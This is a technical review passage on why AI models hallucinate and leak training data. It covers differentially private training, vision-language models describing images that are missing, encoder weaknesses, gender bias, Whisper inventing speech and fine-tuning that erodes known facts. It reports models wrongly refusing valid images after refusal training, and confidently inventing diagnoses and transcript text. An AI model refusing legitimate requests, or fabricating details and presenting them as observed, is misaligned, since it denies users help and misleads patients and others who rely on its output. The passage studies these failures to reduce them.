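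Morris and colleagues conclude that producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues accept this for a single uncalibrated match but reject the broader claim that extraction is unreliable evidence. They tested OLMo 2 and found far more long matches for training text than for unseen text. The two results are compatible. Duplicate passages left in OLMo 2's much larger training set may explain the difference, since Wikipedia passages also appear on many other sites.

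Deduplication compares texts rather than facts, so a phone number on 20 differently worded pages still appears 20 times. Developers also deliberately add repetition back, as the Olmo 3 team did when it repeated its best pages up to seven times. Those pages should at least go through a stricter filter for personal information, since the model is most likely to retain them.

### Training with differential privacy

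Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, including records that nobody recognized as personal. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a tiny probability of exceptions. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model whose entire pretraining satisfied this definition. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), ε was 2 and δ was about 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, a test for whether a record was in the training data that wrongly flags 1% of models trained without the record can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of models trained with it. Someone who was 50% sure that the record was in the data can become at most about 88% sure.

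The usual training method adds two operations to each step. Normally, every example in a batch produces a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes to the weights, and the model moves by the average. Private training first shortens (clips) any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the total:

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ].

Here B is the batch size, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction.

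Suppose a model has one weight and trains on a batch of four examples. Three are ordinary sentences, which would change the weight by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The fourth contains a phone number to which the model gave a low probability, and it would change the weight by 8. The ordinary average would be 2.3, almost entirely because of the phone number. With the clipping limit C set to 1, the 8 is reduced to 1 and the total is 2.2. If the noise added to that total happens to be −0.5, the weight changes by 1.7/4, or about 0.43. Without the phone number, the total before noise would have been 1.2, and one noisy result isn't enough to tell reliably whether the total was 1.2 or 2.2.

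With only four examples, the noise also obscures what the ordinary sentences have in common. VaultGemma's training therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.61. A pattern present in half of a batch's sequences can change the weights about 259,000 times as much as any single sequence can, while the noise stays the same. Choosing the sequences for each batch at random adds protection, because an observer can't know which batches included a given record.

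The team tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization, even counting matches with up to 10% of the text changed. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorized some text. However, the formal guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats copies as separate records. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise the effective ε from 2 to 14, so including the document could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a million. That guarantees almost nothing, so private training also needs deduplication.

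Differential privacy lowers model quality substantially. The VaultGemma team compares its model's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. The table gives both sets of results in percent.

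| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 11.2 | 39.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions answered correctly | 51.8 | 71.3 | – | 51.1 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |

The most telling evidence comes from the science articles, which all date from after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 XL could not have, yet the two models scored about the same. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of privacy, since Gemma 3 has a newer design and Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data, is twice as large. But when Ramesh and colleagues changed only the privacy setting in fine-tuning, stronger privacy also lowered the share of supported claims. On AI topics, the share was 37.7%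 without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the models made errors as well as leaving out what they had failed to learn.

Differentially private training probably reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Suppose a batch contains 900 sequences in a majority dialect and five in a minority one, each contributing a gradient of the maximum length, 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The majority's gradients can add up to 300 times that standard deviation, and the minority's to less than twice it. Clipping makes this worse if the model predicts the minority's text poorly, because poorly predicted text produces the long gradients that clipping shortens. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported this uneven effect in a 2019 paper, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on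 model accuracy*. VaultGemma's published scores don't separate dialects or groups of people, so they don't measure the effect in a pretrained language model.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less training data. Speakers of these languages may therefore face more leakage from ordinary training and a greater loss of quality from private training.

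### Rare facts and repeated passages

Research on hallucination and memorization suggests that reducing one could worsen the other. Models tend to hallucinate about facts that appear once or not at all in their training data, and to memorize passages that appear many times. Repeating a fact so that the model gets it right could therefore make the surrounding text easier to extract, while deleting copies to protect people's privacy could make the model hallucinate more. This is an inference from separate experiments, not the result of a single experiment that varied repetition and measured both failures in a large model.

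Private training sharpens the conflict between protecting privacy and learning rare facts because it deliberately weakens the influence of anything rare. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a dataset of made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even after 900 appearances. These thresholds don't carry over to pretraining, where huge batches make the noise relatively small. VaultGemma, for example, was pretrained with a stricter ε and still learned some trivia.

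Developers could repeat a fact in different words, which gives the model more chances to learn it without memorizing one passage. This helps with public facts but would also make private ones easier to recall. Frequency is also a poor guide to which facts are private. A home address that a harasser posts on 50 websites could be mistaken for common knowledge, and a drug interaction described in a single medical paper for a private detail. Deduplication and differential privacy respond to how often information appears, so someone still has to judge before training whether it was meant to be public.

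## Connecting images and sound to a language model

A language model processes tokens, so developers have to convert a photograph or a recording into a similar form before the model can use it. This adds two sources of hallucination. The conversion can lose details, and the language model can answer from the wording of the question without using the image.

### From image patches to words

The usual design joins a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. A common encoder, CLIP's, cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and turns each of the 576 patches into a list of 1,024 numbers. The projector converts each list x to the length that the language model expects. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a small network with two layers,

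f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and φ is a fixed curve. The language model receives the 576 results along with the tokens of the question and predicts the answer one token at a time.

Developers train the projector alone before they train the larger system. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026), the first stage typically uses 558,000 image-caption pairs and the second 665,000 instructions about images, some of them machine-written (see the section on fine-tuning). The encoder often stays frozen throughout, so later training can't recover details the encoder discards.

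Other developers train on several kinds of data together. In early fusion, the model learns from a mixture of text and images from the start, instead of having vision added to a finished language model. NVIDIA's model, described in *Omni-Vinci* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a compromise. It starts with a finished text model, learns vision and sound separately, and then trains on both together. An extra contrastive objective, similar to CLIP's, brings the representations of a video's pictures and its soundtrack closer together. All these designs still learn mainly by predicting text, an objective that does little to make a model use images.

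### How little a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model gains from using the image. Let Q be a question, V the image and A the correct answer. Training minimizes the average of −log p(A | Q, V). The lowest possible average is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. Ignoring the image therefore costs

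H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the question is "Is there a refrigerator in this kitchen?", the answer in the training data is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always settles the matter. A model that uses the image perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 95%. It then loses 0.07 bits on each kitchen with a refrigerator and 4.32 bits on each kitchen without one, for an average of

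−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If the two answers were equally common, ignoring the image would add a full bit to the model's loss. The more predictable the answers in the training data, the less a model gains from using the image.

Ignoring the image makes predictions slightly worse, so a perfectly trained model would still use it. Real training is imperfect, and in the standard design the language model starts out far better trained than its connection to the encoder. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model therefore improves first by predicting answers from text, which leaves little error to drive learning from the image. This is plausible, but the derivation doesn't prove it. The effect also varies widely by subject. Across ten kinds of images, from chest X-rays to photographed documents, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

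A second gap in training concerns images that are missing or wrong. In a normal training set, every question comes with the image it is about. The loss contains no term for a question with a blank image or with somebody else's X-ray, so nothing in training penalizes a confident answer in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question,

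p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of which images go with question q. In effect, it answers about a typical image. People tend to ask about an X-ray because something on it looks wrong, so the typical image would show a disease.

### Descriptions of absent images

That prediction fits the behavior of commercial models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and gave them to models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without any images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted a mirage when a model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind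 that evaluators often use, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as brain scans and skin photographs, 200 times each without providing an image. It sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named a disease more often. The diseases it frequently made up included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose image fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis. Early fusion doesn't seem to prevent this, since Google describes its Gemini models as multimodal from the start.

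A mirage can also be correct, which makes it hard to detect. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. That share isn't corrected for random guessing, which would get 20% right because each question has five options. Subtracting 20 percentage points from both scores lowers the share to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

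In their most striking result, they fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, after removing the images. On unseen questions from the same test, the model outperformed the leading commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no way to read an X-ray, but it had learned from more than half a million examples which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists presumably hadn't had that practice. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the test than of weakness in the radiologists or the commercial models.

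Test designers often try to find questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check misses some of them. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when it received the same questions with no comment about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes, but they didn't examine its internal states. The instruction to guess might instead just make the model less thorough.

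One recommendation is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining MicroVQA questions was 15.4%, lower than chance. The selection partly explains this, because a compared model that repeats its text-only answers gets every remaining question wrong. The remaining questions are useful for comparing models, but the scores don't measure how well a model sees.

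### Evidence for poor perception

Better vision reduces hallucination, so ignoring images can't be its only cause. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the input to the language model in LLaVA-1.5 and measured accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image.

| Change to the visual input | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Random noise added to the image | 73.9% |
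| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker CLIP encoder | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP) | 86.4% |

Accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the visual input, which supports a causal role for the encoder. The stronger encoder removed 2.2 of the 15.8 points of error, a modest share of about one error in seven, and the experiment covered only one older model. The comparison also depends on whether Xu and colleagues read all the answers in the same way, because reading the same model's answers differently can shift its POPE score by more than 2.2 points, as the first section explained.

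The encoder also affects which errors a model makes. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired images with one true caption and one that contained a specific error, and checked which caption each model assigned a higher probability. Models with CLIP did better on whether an object was present. Models with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, did better on color and action, and models with an encoder trained to recognize text made fewer errors about text. CLIP's weakness is understandable because, to match a picture with its caption, it needs only the details that distinguish that caption from the others in the batch, and few captions mention the color of every object.

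The first stage of projector training seems to matter much less. Gröger and colleagues got most of its benefit from only 10% to 20% of the usual image-caption pairs. They then replaced it with a calculation that uses no pairs at all,

W₁ = V_t diag(σ_t / σ_s) V_sᵀ.

V_s holds the main directions in which the encoder's outputs vary, and σ_s holds the amount of variation along each one. V_t and σ_t are the equivalents for the language model's word representations. The formula lines up the two sets of directions and rescales them, without using any information about which picture goes with which word.

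After the usual second stage, models that started with this projector beat the standard ones in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of the standard score in the other four. On POPE, they did at least as well as the standard models in every combination. Faulty captions in the first stage are therefore unlikely to be a major cause of object hallucination. The experiment doesn't rule out the second stage as a major cause, when the system learns from instructions which answers go with which images.

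Recent models still make basic perceptual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But when the prompts were put in groups of four related ones, these models answered all four correctly every time in only 85.8% of groups on average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers selected prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so the 73% describes this exam rather than everyday use.

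Letting a model work in several steps reduces some visual errors much more than others. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares four models with and without an agent loop, in which a model can act and check its work repeatedly. Across 387 tasks, the loop reduced cases of a misidentified object, person or role from 181 to 147, but reduced cases in which a model mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in space only from 102 to 101. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception.

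### When expectation outweighs the picture

The two explanations are largely compatible, because an expectation matters most when the visual evidence is weak. Probability theory describes how the two should combine:

P(yes | q, v) / P(no | q, v) = [P(yes | q) / P(no | q)] × [P(v | yes, q) / P(v | no, q)].

The first ratio on the right is the expectation from the question, and the second is the evidence from the image. In the kitchen example, the expectation favors a refrigerator by 19 to 1. Suppose the encoder's output is blurry, and only four times as likely without a refrigerator as with one. The combined odds still favor "yes" by almost 5 to 1, so the model hallucinates a refrigerator. If a better encoder produces output that is 100 times as likely without a refrigerator, the odds favor "no" by about 5 to 1. A weaker expectation could also have prevented the hallucination.

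Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this conflict with altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to a chicken, removed pieces from chessboards, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures and was 1% on those of three-legged birds.

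Perfect scores on the original pictures don't prove that the models can count, since a model can answer that a chicken has two legs without using the picture. On the altered pictures, 75.7% of all answers matched the familiar fact, whereas ordinary miscounting would have produced a wider spread of numbers. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, although the stripes or legs were unchanged. In those cases the encoder evidently passed on enough detail for a correct count, and the surroundings triggered the expected answer. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

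On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then declined. All five models are now old, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how current systems perform. The exam by Kelly and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms, because a wrong answer about a picture counts as a perceptual error whether the encoder missed a detail or an expectation overrode it.

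Some cases fit only one explanation. When shown an entirely black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one model that Ahmed and colleagues tested, answered as if the image supported the question 74% of the time. A better encoder can't fix that, because recognizing a black image takes hardly any visual detail. But the question about coffee mugs doesn't suggest how many have no steam, so weakening the model's expectations wouldn't improve the count.

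The length of the answer also matters. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of nearly identical images, one altered just enough to make the model hallucinate. Its POPE accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, but the share of longer captions with a hallucinated object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. A caption's earlier words influence later ones, so once a model has written "a kitchen with a stove and", a refrigerator becomes likely whatever the image shows. Contrastive decoding is meant to reduce this influence while the model writes (see the section on deployment).

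### Guessing the gender of people in obscured images

Social bias can affect a model's answer most when the image doesn't settle the question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models on generated pictures of people in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures per occupation. The people's faces were hidden, and nothing visible indicated their gender. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. But when asked to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly chose "male", even for many jobs that women usually hold.

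| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

The researchers then examined the internal representation of each image patch at successive layers. They compared it with the representations of words such as "father" and "girl", took the 20 closest words and computed

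score = (female words − male words) / 20.

If 15 of the 20 words are female, the score is 0.5. The scores leaned male at every depth for firefighters and construction workers. For florists and hairdressers, they leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply toward the last layers, and the models answered "male". Adding a female direction to the middle layers changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random direction did not, so these representations influence the guess.

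The female association also weakened in the late layers of a base model without instruction tuning, though less. When the model received only the name of an occupation, the association grew stronger in those layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pretraining and from the vision encoder. Attributing it to pretraining is reasonable for the one base model they tested, although that model's pretraining had already combined text and images. Their evidence doesn't establish that the vision encoder is a source, because the association disappears inside the language model and they didn't swap the encoder. The surplus of men in captioned web images may contribute, but nobody has changed that balance and repeated the test.

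A pink hat also roughly halved the association between construction workers and men, and pink scrubs more than doubled the association between nurses and women compared with blue scrubs. Few products require a model to guess a stranger's gender, so the percentages in the table don't predict what ordinary users will read. The internal associations matter more when a company reuses a model's representations to search or rank images, because the search system uses those representations directly, without the cautious wording the model learned for its answers.

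### False transcripts of silence

Sound creates a similar problem when a recording contains pauses. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recognition system, has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript token by token, much as a language model does. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it in *Careless Whisper* (2024) and found that about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people.

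The errors didn't affect all speakers equally. The study compared people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with a control group. Invented text was more common in recordings with a larger share of time without speech, and long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia. A system with a low average error rate can therefore still attribute invented statements to people who may find it especially hard to correct the record. Without the recording, a reader of a medical or legal transcript can't tell an invented sentence from a real one.

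This probably happens because the decoder keeps predicting plausible text when the audio contains little information. It resembles a mirage, except that Whisper had some supervision on silence, since its training included some segments without speech, according to OpenAI's 2022 paper. A mid-sentence pause may still be harder than a silent segment, because the words before it strongly suggest that more will follow. Developers can cut out silence before transcription, but a detector that mistakes slow or slurred speech for silence would delete words spoken by some of the same people.

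The study's 1% figure describes Whisper as it was in 2023, not current systems. Newer models that combine sound and pictures can fail in other ways. Ye and colleagues found that captions based on only the pictures or only the sound can misrepresent a video. For a film about deep-sea exploration, a model that processed only the pictures described it as being about human technology, and one that processed only the soundtrack described the Earth's interior. They had another language model reconcile the two captions before using them as training data. This corrects errors in one caption that the other reveals, but not errors that both share.

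### Teaching a model to decline

If models answer questions about missing images because their training never covers that case, the obvious fix is to add it to the training. TIDE, a method from Ahmed and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains only the projector, so that the correct image's representation is closer to the question's than the wrong images' representations are. The second fine-tunes the language model on each question four times, with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. The model is trained to give the normal answer in the first case and to refuse in the other three.

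They applied the same recipe to ten models, some with several random seeds, for 15 training runs in total. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate for missing or wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Both sets of rates are probably somewhat too high, since the automatic judge flagged more mirages than human annotators did. The rate also fell on MMStar, a separate test, from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy on valid images.

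Their experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which examples matter. The table gives results after fine-tuning the language model alone.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Mirages, black image | Mirages, same domain | Mirages, different domain | Valid images wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
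| Correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Fine-tuning on correct images alone made the model answer almost every time, whatever the image. Some of this effect probably comes from learning to give short answers, because instructing the original model to answer directly also doubled its overall mirage rate, to 89.9%. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images didn't transfer to invalid ones. It needed training examples of the kinds of bad input it should reject. Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest to recognize, because this requires fine perception that these models often lack.

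The theory behind the first stage is less secure. Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about a contrastive loss that scores each of K images by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. A model that ignores the image has a loss of log K, and no model can do better than

log K − I(A; V | Q).

So this loss can penalize ignoring the image by at most the same small amount as before. In the kitchen example, adding it with equal weight would raise the penalty from 0.29 bits to at most 0.57. The researchers trained with this loss only as a diagnostic, and it left the mirage rate near its original level. The final method uses a different contrast, which compares questions and images by cosine similarity, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Without the second stage, that contrast raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. TIDE's success therefore supports the argument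 about missing training examples, not the theorem.

The main drawback is that the model also refuses to answer questions about valid images. Across four random seeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of the time, and the seeds with the fewest mirages had the most wrongful refusals. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the model refused on 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can reduce wrongful refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this lowered the wrongful refusal rate from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%.

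Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose a clinic submits 1,000 scans and 10 of them are blank, belong to the wrong patient or show the wrong body part, with these faults in the same proportions as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE would prevent three or four mirages and add about 120 needless refusals. Those refusals may be acceptable for avoiding a false diagnosis if they only prompt someone to check the upload, but probably not if they leave a blind user without a description of the street ahead.

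## Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model forget facts. If a company fine-tunes an assistant on questions about its new products, the assistant may learn about the products but start giving wrong answers to unrelated questions that it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in controlled experiments for *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so the term doesn't cover inventing a birthday for someone whose birthday the model never knew.

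### How new facts damage old ones

The researchers first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on four kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. They asked each question 20 times with different worked examples, and classed a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the known training facts indicates whether the model has learned the question-and-answer format. Accuracy on the unknown facts indicates whether it has learned anything new, and accuracy on the held-out facts indicates whether it has kept the facts it could already recall.

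During the first one or two passes through the data, the model mostly learned the format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts in the data, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell more, from about 64% to 43%, on facts that the model had recalled only some of the time. However, training only on well-known facts cut accuracy from about 16% to 5% on facts that the model could barely recall.

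The model might forget because it runs out of capacity. Fine-tuning might also teach it a general habit of answering without knowing, since every training example rewards an answer. Or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers.

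The loss also grew with the degree of resemblance. With 10,000 places, it was 10.3 points for name-like identifiers, 7.2 points when one piece of each name was random, 3.8 points when two pieces were random, and 2.1 points for random identifiers.

The model was unlikely to run out of capacity at this scale. Choosing among 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million places need about 8 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated in the section on personal data, this model can store more than 5 billion bits. The experiment is also evidence against the habit of answering as an explanation, because training rewarded an answer equally for both kinds of name. But this evidence applies only to facts the model once knew. Such a habit could still produce false answers about things the model never knew, which the study's definition excludes.

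Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix that all facts share. Let k be the internal representation of a place name and u that of a country. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score that the model gives Greece when asked about Milan by roughly

η · ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer that the model predicted before the step. The last factor measures the overlap between the two names. It is large for Bergadena and small for a random identifier, so the same lesson pushes Milan toward Greece in one case and hardly at all in the other. Many such pushes add up, and the model forgets where Milan is once another country's score passes Italy's. This account predicts which new facts will cause more forgetting, but not how much.

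### Self-distillation and partial freezing

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while limiting how far its predictions move. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continued training on all the facts while minimizing

L = L_task + λτ² · average of KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student).

L_task is the usual next-token loss. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the model in training (the "student") have moved from the teacher's at each token. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the student learn new facts more slowly.

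The penalty seems to work by protecting the relative probabilities of plausible answers. Restricting it to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, whereas using 76 random tokens didn't help. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less.

When a model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can freeze part of it. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the small model the format but almost no new facts.

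| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Freezing is less dependable than it appears in the table. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights didn't prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single part of each attention layer. Self-distillation still worked in these models, with held-out accuracy of about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

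The researchers also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They measured response quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each response with a reference answer.

| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval score | Held-out facts correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
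| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, measured from the highest accuracy in any run. Measured from the base model, the drop is only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. AlpacaEval scores also varied by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation's small lead on that benchmark is weak evidence of an advantage. General instruction data probably does much less damage than a dataset in which half the facts are new.

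### Attention to names and shared wording

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give a different explanation. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a model the details of 2,000 of them through extra pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When all the questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, and accuracy on other facts fell by a smaller amount. Questions about unknown people did much less harm when the training data also included questions about the same attribute for known people.

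Dang and colleagues report that in a model that learns new facts, attention shifts away from the person's name and toward the surrounding words when it answers. Accuracy fell along with attention to the name. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift in attention is one cause of them.

One remedy is to end training with known facts. When the last 20% of the examples concerned known people, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known people, and higher than when the same examples were shuffled. This takes less compute than self-distillation, which runs a second model throughout training.

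The damage spread mainly through similar wording. After the model had learned about unknown people in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning and different wording. Kaplan's team found that resemblance between names matters, while Dang's team found that resemblance between questions does. Both can be right. Kaplan's invented places all appeared in the same question, so wording can't explain the gap between Bergadena and a random identifier, and Dang's invented people all had the same kind of name, so names can't explain the gap between tasks.

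The explanations differ on where the damage occurs. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, so forgetting doesn't require any change to the attention weights. That doesn't rule out Dang's account, since altered feed-forward layers can change what later layers attend to.

Checking what a model knows before fine-tuning can also help teach it to abstain. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Hanning Zhang and colleagues marked training answers as sure or unsure, depending on whether the model had got them right on its own. After fine-tuning, the models were better at declining questions outside their knowledge. The labels depend on what each model knows, so developers have to redo them for each new model.

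### Instructions about pictures the writer never saw

Fine-tuning data can also teach an image-reading model to hallucinate. LLaVA's developers needed conversations about pictures, but the version of GPT-4 they used in early 2023 accepted only text. They gave it human-written captions and the positions of objects in each picture, and it wrote about 158,000 examples from these.

A writer that can't see the picture has to guess at anything its notes leave out. Suppose the notes c for a photograph of a kitchen don't mention curtains. Whether the writer adds a detail d about curtains then depends only on the notes:

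p(d | c, image) = p(d | c).

If a writer that can't see the pictures mentions curtains for 40% of such kitchens, the model being trained gets the lowest loss by giving curtains a 40% chance in all of them, including kitchens without any. Using more detail from the pictures doesn't reduce the loss. A writer that can see the pictures avoids this problem, though it may still misread them.

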